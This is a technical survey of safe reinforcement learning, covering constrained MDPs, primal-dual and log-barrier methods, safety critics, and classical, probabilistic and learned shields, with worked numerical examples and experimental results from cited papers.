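Many methods need several of these. For example, the algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* needs a known transition function, a safe seed and a Lipschitz constant. A transition graph is useful even without probabilities, because the "never" requirement depends only on which transitions are possible. Xiong and colleagues show that an agent can compute its safe actions if it knows all possible next states and all unsafe states.

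### Putting a price on cost

If the operator knows the full model of a constrained MDP, they can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. In the usual formulation, which Kushwaha and colleagues explain, the unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The best policy may have to choose actions at random. If a fast route has a cost of 50, a slow one has no cost and the limit on expected cost is 25, the best policy takes the fast route half the time.

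Without a model, many algorithms use a primal-dual method, which puts a price λ on cost. The agent learns to maximise r − λc instead of r, and the algorithm regularly adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)),

where J_c is the expected cost of the current policy and α is a step size. If the policy exceeds the limit, the price rises and the agent becomes more careful. If it stays below the limit, the price falls.

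The penalty weight rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit, so this method usually allows violations during training. The algorithm of Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, starts with a penalty weight of zero. They argue that an agent without prior information about the constraint can't keep every policy within the limit, because it observes the constraint values only after choosing a policy. Over T steps, both the regret and the total violation grow roughly as √T. The total violation is a sum over all episodes, so episodes below the limit offset those above it.

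The algorithm explores by mixing some uniformly random actions into its policy and raising the estimated value of poorly known actions, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the data cover all states. It does assume that transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear functions of features the designer has chosen, and neither bound holds if they aren't. The proof also assumes that some policy meets the limit with some margin (the Slater condition). The agent doesn't have to know this policy, but the size of the margin determines how large the penalty weight on cost may need to be.

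Other methods of this type, like that of Castellano and colleagues, assume that the agent can sample any action in any state, which requires a simulator. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares seven algorithms. Four of them need a simulator, so their proofs don't apply to learning on a physical machine.

### Starting from a safe policy

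An agent that already has a safe policy can keep every later policy within the cost limit too. In *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), the agent starts with a baseline policy and its expected cost per episode, C_b, which is below the limit C. The baseline may perform badly and may never visit most states, so running it for longer wouldn't give the agent enough information.

The agent runs only the baseline at first, which shows it how the environment responds along the baseline's usual paths. It then chooses a new policy before each episode using three adjustments to its estimates:

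- It adds an error margin to every estimated cost, so poorly known actions look expensive.
- It adds a larger bonus to every estimated reward, so the same actions also look attractive.
- It assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that are consistent with its data.

If β is the error margin for a cost, β′ the error margin for the transition probabilities, and H the number of steps per episode, the cost rises by β + Hβ′ and the reward by (3Hβ + H²β′)/(C − C_b). Both margins shrink as the agent tries an action more often. The reward bonus is necessary because the added cost alone would discourage exploration. Bura and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm with a weaker form of optimism repeatedly returned to its baseline for long stretches.

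The favourable transition probabilities could make a dangerous policy look safe, but the error margin in the cost is large enough to offset this. So with high probability, every policy the agent uses has an expected cost below the limit, starting from the first episode. With S states and A actions, regret over K episodes grows roughly as SH³√(AK)/(C − C_b).

The initial phase can be long, since its length grows as S²AH⁴/(C − C_b)². One test environment has three states in a ring (S = 3), two actions (A = 2), six steps per episode (H = 6), a cost limit of C = 3 and a baseline cost of C_b = 0.6. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives about 4,000 episodes, but it would give about 65,000 if the baseline cost were 2.4. In simulations of this ring and of a media-streaming system, DOPE never exceeded the limit on expected cost, while a purely optimistic algorithm exceeded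 it repeatedly.

DOPE's proof assumes that every episode begins in the same state, so it no longer applies if one bad episode wrecks the machine. The proof also requires the baseline's stated cost to be correct, though it doesn't require the baseline to cover the state space. If the true cost is above the limit, the agent breaks the limit from the first episode. If it is below the limit but higher than stated, the initial phase may be too short, and the agent may find no policy that passes its own test.

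A limit on expected cost leaves a lot of room for risk. Some related methods decide at random before each episode whether to run the baseline or a new policy. In the ring, an episode can cost at most 6, even under an unknown policy. The agent can therefore run such a policy with a probability of up to 44% and stay within the limit of 3, since 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 6 is just under 3. However, 44% of episodes may then cost twice the limit.

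The margin between the baseline's cost and the limit determines how often the agent can explore. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that the agent can safely widen this margin first. If the baseline has margin d and the best possible margin is ρ, their algorithm finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 within roughly 1/(dρ) episodes, then uses that policy as the new baseline.

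This reduces regret over T episodes from roughly √T/d to √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). With d = 0.1, ρ = 2 and a million episodes, regret falls from 10,000 to about 505, ignoring constants and other factors. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that always stays within the limit can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier algorithm finds its own baseline, but it exceeds the limit while searching.

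### Keeping away from the limit

DOPE has to estimate a model, which is difficult in large environments. Ni and Kamgarpour use a policy gradient method, which changes the parameters of a policy step by step in the direction that increases its expected reward. To keep the policy safe, they add a log barrier to the objective:

B = V₀ + η log V₁,

where V₀ is the expected total reward, V₁ is the slack (how far the policy's expected cost is below the limit), and η is a small weight. With several limits, each has its own logarithm. As the slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls toward minus infinity, so the gradient pushes the policy away from the limit. With η = 0.1, the gradient of the slack has a weight of 0.1 when the slack is 1, and a weight of 10 when it is 0.01.

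The agent must start from a policy known to meet the limits with some slack. Before each update, it runs the current policy many times to estimate the slack and the gradient. It then makes the step small enough that the next policy should still be safe, even if the true slack is at the low end of the estimate. Accurate estimates take more samples near the limit, and halving the slack multiplies the number of samples in the bound by 16.

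The method needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples to get within about ε of the best policy, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. A comparable method whose policies meet the limit only on average over training needs on the order of ε⁻⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. Ni and Kamgarpour call this difference the price of safe exploration, but they leave open whether every safe method needs the extra samples.

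Relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy is an exploration assumption about the policy's Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly small changes in the policy's parameters affect its action probabilities, averaged over the states and actions the agent visits. The assumption requires the matrix's smallest non-zero eigenvalue to stay above some constant μ > 0 for every safe policy. It fails as softmax policies, the usual choice when there are finitely many actions, become nearly deterministic, because the agent then hardly ever tries the alternatives and gets almost no information about them.

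If the assumption fails, the policy can get stuck far from the best one, because a small gradient no longer shows that the policy is good. The policy still stays within the limits, because the safety half of the proof relies on a different assumption. This second assumption is that whenever the policy is close to a limit, some small change of parameters moves it away at a guaranteed minimum rate. Without this second assumption, the slack can shrink to around e^(−1/η), about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for η = 0.05, and the number of samples needed becomes enormous.

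A designer can enforce the exploration assumption for softmax policies by bounding their parameters. This keeps every action's probability above zero, so an agent at the edge of a cliff always has some chance of stepping off. A limit on expected cost can allow such falls if they are rare enough, but a requirement that the agent never fall rules out the policy.

### Learning to predict failure

A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train theirs to overestimate this probability so that the agent acts more cautiously. The training raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. An action the agent now favours but has rarely tried therefore gets an especially high estimate.

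Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate of the action's failure probability. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold falls as the recent failure rate approaches the permitted rate χ. With χ at 3%, a recent rate of 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.02%.

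The paper proves that, with high probability, each new policy's failure probability is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2κ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, κ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions can change the risk in any one state. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and both κ and ε_C at 0.01, the last term is about 14, but a probability cannot exceed 1. In that case, the bound is useful only if Δ is at least about 0.14.

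The method doesn't assume the agent has visited every state, but the bound depends on the critic being cautious enough in the states the agent visits. Δ is an average over the states earlier policies visited, so an overestimate in common states can hide an underestimate in a rare, dangerous one. Early in training, the network's errors are large and the theory doesn't fully account for them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues observed quite a few failures even with χ set to zero. They say that an agent that learns only from a failure signal has to fail a few times.

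In simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, while performing the tasks as well or better. Failures per episode fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, which may be good enough for a robot arm that sometimes knocks over a block. Walking was so difficult that they first gave the four-legged robot a controller trained to keep it standing.

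## Computing a shield from a known model

A safety critic needs examples of failure to learn to predict it. If the operator knows how the environment can respond to each action, a program can find the dangerous actions before the agent acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that later papers call the classical shield. If the shield's model is correct, the agent never breaks the safety rules during or after training.

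### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn to keep the heater's energy use low without knowing how it depends on the water level. The operator knows that water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

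The first step is to write these rules as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the agent's action and an observation of the tank every second. Its states record the valve's position and how recently it changed, because whether an action is allowed at a given water level can depend on when the valve last moved. Any violation sends the automaton to an error state. Designers can write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at each time step, and existing algorithms turn the formula into an automaton.

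The second step is to build an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment. For the tank, this is another automaton, which lists the water levels that can follow each combination of water level and valve position. It contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater, which does not affect safety. An abstraction must include everything the environment can do, though it may also include behaviour that never happens.

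The third step combines the two automata into a safety game. One player controls the valve, and an opponent picks any flow rates the abstraction allows. The valve player loses if the rules' automaton reaches its error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

A program solves the game by working backward, as the overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains. It starts with the set of unsafe states. It then adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a reply that leads into the set, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can avoid violations forever. The running time is proportional to the size of the game.

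Finally, the shield keeps only the actions that lead back into the winning region whatever the opponent does. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The level can rise to 99 litres from 93, but it can reach 100 from 94, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, in which the tank can lose 3 litres, so the shield allows closing it only at 4 litres or more.

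Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. No safe shield built from the same abstraction is more permissive, meaning that none leaves more safe policies unchanged. A coarser abstraction allows the environment more possible behaviors, so the shield has to block more actions.

### Before the agent or after it

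A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before each decision. A post-shield lets the agent pick any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of safe actions. Several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, even with a finished policy that no longer learns, but it can disrupt learning because the agent proposes one action and receives the reward for another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider having the agent either record a penalty for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward that followed. Unsafe actions may remain in the final policy either way, so the shield has to stay on after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out.

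The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path, while agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on a worse one.

An agent trained with a shield may come to depend on it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep Q-learning agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake and then tested them without the shield. In most of these experiments, the agents trained with a shield behaved less safely than agents that had never had one, even when they had received a penalty for every blocked action.

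Removing the shield gradually seems to work better than switching it off suddenly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each of six grid tasks. Agents without a shield broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 episodes during learning. The average was 1,867 when the shield switched off suddenly partway through, and 27 when it acted with a steadily falling probability. After training, agents whose shield had been faded out caused 5 violations, against 1,023 for agents that never had one. Agents that kept the shield caused none, so fading it out makes sense only where an occasional violation is tolerable.

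### Why learning still converges

From the agent's point of view, the shield is part of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the two together as a product MDP, in which each state pairs an environment state with a shield state. With a pre-shield, the agent can choose only the actions on the shield's list. With a post-shield, every action remains available, but a blocked action has the same effects as its replacement. The product is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the product.

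This argument requires the shield to stay the same while the agent learns. If a post-shield picks replacements at random, the probabilities must stay fixed. The agent also has to observe the shield's state, unless safety depends only on what the agent already observes. In the tank, the shield's state includes the time since the valve last moved. Without this information, the same action would sometimes work and sometimes not, and the agent couldn't tell why.

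The convergence proof still depends on the learner's own exploration condition. Q-learning must try every remaining action in every state of the product MDP infinitely often, but with a classical shield these tries are safe. On the cliff-edge square, the shield removes the one move that leads over the edge, and epsilon-greedy picks at random among the other three, so Q-learning can converge without the agent falling.

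However, the shield doesn't help the agent reach every state, and it can make some states unreachable. Suppose two parts of a map are joined by a single bridge that might collapse. The shield stops the agent from crossing, so a communicating MDP is no longer communicating, and the agent can learn only about the side where it started. The agent also converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy if the abstraction is coarse.

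The guarantee again depends on exploration when the agent must also reach a goal. The shields of Carr and colleagues keep the agent out of dead ends but can't push it toward the goal. Their proof that the agent reaches the goal assumes a fair policy, which takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. The proof doesn't limit the number of steps this takes. In a task called Evade, a random policy reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with a shield, compared with about 1% without one.

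Shields often speed up learning because the agent wastes less time on failures. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, the water-tank agents found the best policy much sooner with a shield. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but made no difference to the score.

### Accepting some risk

A classical shield treats a one-in-a-million risk of an accident like a certainty. If every action carries some risk, no such shield exists, and where one does exist, it may leave the agent few actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in a slippery corridor with a pit, where the classical shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent that optimized only for reward.

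Probabilistic shields use a model with transition probabilities. For each state s, a program computes V_min(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in a bad state and 0 in a state from which the agent can stay safe for certain. Everywhere else it satisfies

V_min(s) = min R(s, a), with R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_min(s′),

where the minimum runs over the actions a and the sum over the next states s′. R(s, a) is the risk of an action if the agent acts as safely as possible afterward.

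Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use these numbers to define a δ-shield, which allows an action a in state s if

δ · R(s, a) ≤ V_min(s).

With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. If the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action with any risk for any δ above 0. Some shields therefore limit the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk instead of their ratio, or set an absolute limit on R(s, a).

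Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where it looked ahead ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it never won with or without the shield. Ten steps were too few to stop several ghosts from surrounding it. Its average score was still much higher with the shield.

A δ-shield tests each action separately and assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards. An example from Heck and colleagues shows what goes wrong when the agent is less careful. Suppose an agent passes through three stages, and the limit on its risk of disaster for the whole trip is 20%. At each of the first two stages, it can take either a shortcut with a 10% chance of disaster or a harmless detour. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% risk.

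The safest policy has a risk of 10%. Taking the first shortcut raises this to 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), which is less than double, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. If the agent survives, the lowest possible risk from there is again 10%, and the shield allows the second shortcut for the same reason. But an agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A shield that blocks actions with a risk above 20% would also allow both shortcuts.

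Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation highly likely. They mention a stricter version that assumes the worst about later choices, but it may leave the agent with no allowed action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends the local test, arguing that the alternative is hard to compute and blocks actions because of risks the agent has already survived. This is reasonable if the operator wants to limit the risk of each decision, but it doesn't meet a requirement that limits the risk of the whole run.

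### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the limit on the whole run is zero, the classical shield enforces it and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

Suppose the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.5. A coin toss sends the agent to a left room or a right room. Each room has a risky action that always leads to a bad state and a safe action that never does. A policy that takes the risky action in only one room, whether left or right, reaches a bad state with probability 0.5, which is acceptable. A policy that takes it in both rooms always reaches a bad state.

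Now suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the risky action.

- If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the policy that takes a risk only in the left room, although this policy is safe.
- If the shield allows it, the shield has to block the risky action in the right room, because otherwise the policy that takes both risks gets through. It then interferes with the policy that takes a risk only in the right room, which is also safe.

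The shield has to choose because its only inputs are the history so far and the agent's proposed action. The probability of a bad state also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which no amount of computing power can recover from those inputs. An operator who could read the agent's whole policy in advance could calculate its risk directly, but a shield is meant to work for any policy, including one that is still changing.

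### Giving up some safety or some permissiveness

Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk along the actual path and blocks any risky action that would push the total over the limit. In the three-stage example, the limit leaves room for 10 percentage points of extra risk. The first shortcut uses 9 of them, so the shield allows it and then blocks the second. An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow unsafe ones. In the coin-toss example, it allows the risky action in both rooms, since each adds only 0.5 to the total.

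The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It blocks the first shortcut because the agent might take the second one too, which would bring the risk to 27.1%. After the detour, even the worst continuation has a risk of 19%, so the shield allows the second shortcut. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but it blocks many safe policies.

A saturated shield also meets the limit, but allowing any further policy would break it. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the risk only in the left room and another only in the right. Such shields always exist, though there may be no practical way to compute one exactly. Heck and colleagues work toward one by starting from the classical shield and going through a log of the agent's choices. They allow an additional choice only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit still meets the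 limit. The order of the log matters because allowing a useless choice early can leave too little risk to allow a better one later.

The shield can also grow while the agent runs, as long as it changes only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it would allow the risky action only in whichever room the coin toss had chosen, and the agent would always reach a bad state.

The table gives results for a simulated delivery drone whose agent ignored safety, with a limit of 20%.

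| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield (limit on the difference in risk) | 24% | 100% |
| Built while the agent runs | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |
| Built from a log, ignoring the path taken so far | 5% | 24% |

The δ-shield blocked no actions here and failed to keep risk within the limit. In a power-management task, it also blocked no actions, even though the risk limit was 1% and the agent's risk was 48%. The shields built from data kept risk within every limit and usually restricted the agent less than the classical shield did.

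When the drone acted at random, the two data-built shields that take the path into account allowed 72% of choices, no more than the classical shield. The data-built shield that ignores the path allowed 81%. The δ-shield allowed 84% and happened to stay within the 20% limit. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one throughout. Building a good shield also takes data, though in most tasks the first 40,000 of the million logged steps brought nearly all of the improvement.

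### What the model has to get right

All these guarantees hold only if the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent's player wins automatically if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because a shield can't account for behaviour its model excludes. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, which might add 9 litres and flood the room.

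Extra transitions in the model do less harm than missing ones. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against bad states remains safe if its model contains transitions that never occur, though it may block more than necessary. Probabilistic shields also need accurate probabilities, and Jansen and colleagues note that errors in these accumulate as the shield looks further ahead. No shield can correct faulty inputs. If a vision system mistakes a person for a shadow, the shield will check the wrong state.

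The model also has to be small enough to analyse. Jansen and colleagues reduced one Pac-Man maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by leaving out which dots the player had already eaten, since this affects only the score. They also calculated the danger from each ghost separately. The computation for their largest maze still took about six hours.

Könighofer and colleagues avoid this preparation by checking actions while the agent runs. In their Snake game, the agent makes a decision only at crossings, so the shield can analyse the next crossing while the snake is on its way there. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second. A simpler Q-learning agent with a 15-step shield won 96 of 100 test games, compared with 54 for an agent trained and tested without a shield. The computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps and has no guaranteed maximum, so the agent needs a safe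 way to wait in case the analysis finishes late. The shield also misses any danger further ahead than the number of steps it checks.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

The shields described so far require the environment's exact state, which a robot with a limited view may be unable to determine. Carr and colleagues' shield instead tracks the belief support, the set of all states the environment could be in given the past actions and observations. After each action, a program lists every state that could follow from any state in the set and removes those that don't fit the new observation. This requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

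The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe from every set of possible states that might result. Switching on a light, for instance, is usually harmless but dangerous if there is a gas leak, so the shield forbids it as long as a leak is possible. Gathering information can make blocked actions available again. In Evade, the agent has to get past a faster robot that it can see only at close range. When the shield blocked two directions, the agent scanned the whole grid, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

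With the shield, agents had no violations on any of the six tasks, during or after training. An agent that received the belief support as an extra input but had no shield still made unsafe choices, because the belief support only shows where the agent might be, not what an action will lead to. Computing the shields took a few minutes at most, but the tasks were small. Evade has 4,232 states, and two of the others have fewer than 400.

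### Tools for building shields

Until recently, anyone who wanted a shield had to write the model in a specialist language and connect the result to the learning program by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces two tools that automate much of this work. TempestPy is a Python library that takes a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and computes the risk of every action once, before training. It then adds a pre-shield or post-shield to an environment written for Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. MiniGridSafe is a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and hostile characters, and it generates the model for each world automatically.

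In one of these worlds, the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. Agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% fell in only a few times during training, while an agent without a shield kept falling in even after it had learned to reach the goal. The threshold applies to each action separately, assuming the safest behaviour afterward, so a nonzero threshold doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, for the same reason that a δ-shield doesn't. In a second world, a threshold of zero kept the agent away from a pursuer, modelled as an opponent that may move in the worst possible way.

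MiniGridSafe is convenient for learning how shields work and for comparing learning algorithms. It can't test how well a shield works when its model is wrong, because the model and the world come from the same description. TempestPy also has to list every state one by one, which limits it to small models. For a real machine, somebody has to write the model and a function that translates sensor readings into the model's states, or the agent has to learn the model from experience.

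## Learning the shield's model while the agent explores

A shield needs a model, and an agent that has to learn this model from experience needs data about what each action does. Gathering those data without a shield exposes the agent to the dangers the shield is meant to prevent. An operator could let the agent explore freely, build a model from its records and then switch the shield on, but this would not prevent accidents during the exploration.

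The alternative is to start with a poor shield and improve it as data come in. The designer then has to decide whether the shield should allow actions that haven't been tried. If it does, the agent learns which ones are dangerous by taking them, but if it doesn't, the agent may never learn which ones are harmless.

### Allowing whatever is unknown

Two methods from 2022 allow untried actions. Both learn from traces, which are records of the agent's actions and the observations that followed. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* starts with a shield that allows everything. After each round of exploration, a program infers an MDP from the traces and uses it to compute the next shield. The experiments ran for 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes. Somebody first has to reduce the traces to what matters for safety. The traces also have to include some violations, because the program can't infer a danger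 that never appears in its data.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) tried to learn more from each accident. Their program arranges the agent's traces as a tree, treats every branching point as a separate state, and then merges states from which the same actions had the same results. If an action caused a crash in one of the merged states, the shield blocks it in all of them.

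The standard merging algorithm merges two states unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is little data, so the algorithm merges too much and the shield blocks safe actions. Waga and colleagues merge two states only if they share a long enough sequence of actions and results.

Waga and colleagues compared three methods on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each, and the dynamic shield had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. In a car-racing game, it cut these episodes by about 77% compared with ordinary learning. In a grid world with a second robot that moved at random, it cut them by only about a fifth, from 6,996 to 5,623. The final controllers in the grid world were also less safe, with 73% of test episodes free of undesired behaviour, against 80% without a shield. They suspect that the merging also blocked some useful exploration.

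Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model includes everything the real system can do. The merging algorithm will find such a model if the traces contain a set of action sequences called a characteristic set. But the shield interferes with exploration, so the agent may never collect the whole set. They argue that a smaller set is enough. If the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows, and the episodes are long enough, the shield eventually blocks every unsafe action. This condition is the sufficient-exploration assumption again, and it gives safety only in the limit, after an unknown number of accidents.

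Other learned shields use neural networks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter description, and adjust the shield's caution as the agent learns. Heck and colleagues point out that a learned shield gives provable safety only if its model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

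### Known transitions, unknown probabilities

A guarantee of that kind is easier to get if the operator knows part of the model beforehand. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator knows the transition graph and the unsafe states but not the probabilities. For a robot on a slippery walkway, the operator knows that a step can end on the walkway or over the edge, but not how often each happens. A classical shield needs only this knowledge, but it would close the walkway altogether because a fall is possible.

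Brorholt and colleagues want the shield to accept small risks, so they have to estimate those risks. A program counts how often each action has led to each next state and turns the counts into an interval for every transition probability. The result is an interval MDP, which has intervals in place of exact probabilities.

Suppose that, based on the data, an action has between a 10% and 30% chance of causing a fall, and the operator accepts at most 20%. A robust shield uses the worst value in the interval, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the best value, 10%, and allows it.

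To look further ahead, the robust shield uses W_h(s, a), the lowest probability of staying safe for h steps that the intervals permit, if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible:

W_h(s, a) = min Σ P(s′ | s, a) max W_{h−1}(s′, a′).

The minimum is taken over all transition probabilities inside the intervals, and the maximum over the next actions a′. An optimistic shield replaces the minimum with a maximum. The shield allows an action if W_h is at least 1 − θ, with defaults of θ = 5% and h = 100 steps. If no action qualifies, the shield allows every action within one percentage point of the safest.

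Because of this fallback, the agent always has an action to take, but θ is not a firm limit on risk. Like a δ-shield, this shield doesn't limit the risk of a whole run.

Brorholt and colleagues compute the shield with the method from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper starts from a fixed dataset, but they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes from all the data the agent has collected so far. Meanwhile, the agent learns its policy by Q-learning.

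### What it costs to be sure

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives intervals with a guarantee. If an outcome occurred in a fraction p̂ of n tries, the interval is

p̂ ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where δ is the probability that the interval misses the true value. A guarantee for the whole model requires every interval to be right at once, so, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains, the permitted error has to be shared among all the transitions. Brorholt and colleagues permit a total error of 10%. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, that leaves 0.0001 for each.

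Suppose a step on the walkway has a true slip rate of 1%, and the operator wants to certify that the rate is below 5%. If the observed rate matches the true one, the interval has to extend no more than four percentage points to either side. This takes

n = ln(2/0.0001) / (2 × 0.04²) ≈ 3,095 tries,

during which the robot slips about 31 times. If every slip destroys the robot, the operator loses 31 robots to certify one action in one state. Even an action that never slips needs about 1,981 tries.

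Looking far ahead makes this much worse. If every one of 100 steps could end in a fall, the upper bound on the risk at each step has to be about 0.05% to keep the total below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 19 million tries of each action, even if the robot never slips.

By default, Brorholt and colleagues therefore use an estimate that needs fewer tries, called linearly updating intervals, from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). It starts from an assumed interval, weighted as if it came from a few earlier tries. If the interval initially covers nearly everything from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 10 tries, its upper end after n tries and k slips is roughly (10 + k)/(10 + n). At a slip rate of 1%, this falls below 5% after about 240 tries and an average of 2.4 slips. However, this method doesn't guarantee that the interval contains the true probability.

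Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples from a distribution that never changes. A robot whose tyres wear down as it trains breaks this condition. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* includes a version of the linearly updating intervals for environments that change over time.

### How caution starves the shield of data

Brorholt and colleagues found that, in practice, a robust shield that starts out strict can fail to relax as data accumulate. The interval for an untried action covers almost every possibility, so the shield treats any untried action that could lead to disaster as almost certain to do so. If the shield blocks the action, the agent collects no data about it, the interval stays wide, and the action stays blocked forever, however safe it really is.

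This happens because the shield considers only the worst case. An action that has failed a hundred times and an untried action can have the same worst case, although the first is known to be dangerous and the second may be harmless. At the start, every action looks equally bad, so the fallback rule lets the agent choose freely. But once there is enough data to certify one route as safe, the shield no longer needs the fallback there and may confine the agent to that route.

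Brorholt and colleagues deal with this by letting random exploration ignore the shield. The agent takes the best action the shield allows on 95% of steps. On the other 5%, it picks at random from all actions, including the blocked ones.

This lets the agent keep collecting data but loses the protection a classical shield offers during exploration. On the cliff-edge square, the agent can again step off at random, even after the data have shown that the move is fatal, because a uniformly random choice doesn't distinguish known dangers from unknown actions any better than the worst case does. As future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest steering exploration toward poorly known actions, which would at least avoid repeating known mistakes. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later.

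### Five environments, 21 configurations

The experiments covered five small environments, with between 202 and 2,000 states:

- An aircraft has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random.
- An ant has to get around a predator, and is more likely to slip toward it the closer it gets.
- An agent looks for several goals on ground with holes in it.
- An agent chooses between two roads, one safe and one more rewarding but risky, and then follows its choice for 100 steps.
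- An agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, which may drag it in.

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. They compared their adaptive shield with two baselines, an agent without a shield that received a penalty for each violation and an agent with an "oracle" shield, computed in the same way but from the true probabilities.

In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle shield. Shielding made the most difference at the gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes because the frequent rewards outweighed the penalties. The figure was 4.5% with the oracle shield and about 4% with the adaptive shield. But the average reward was 8.27 with the adaptive shield and 19.86 with the oracle, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the agent's reward by more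 than half.

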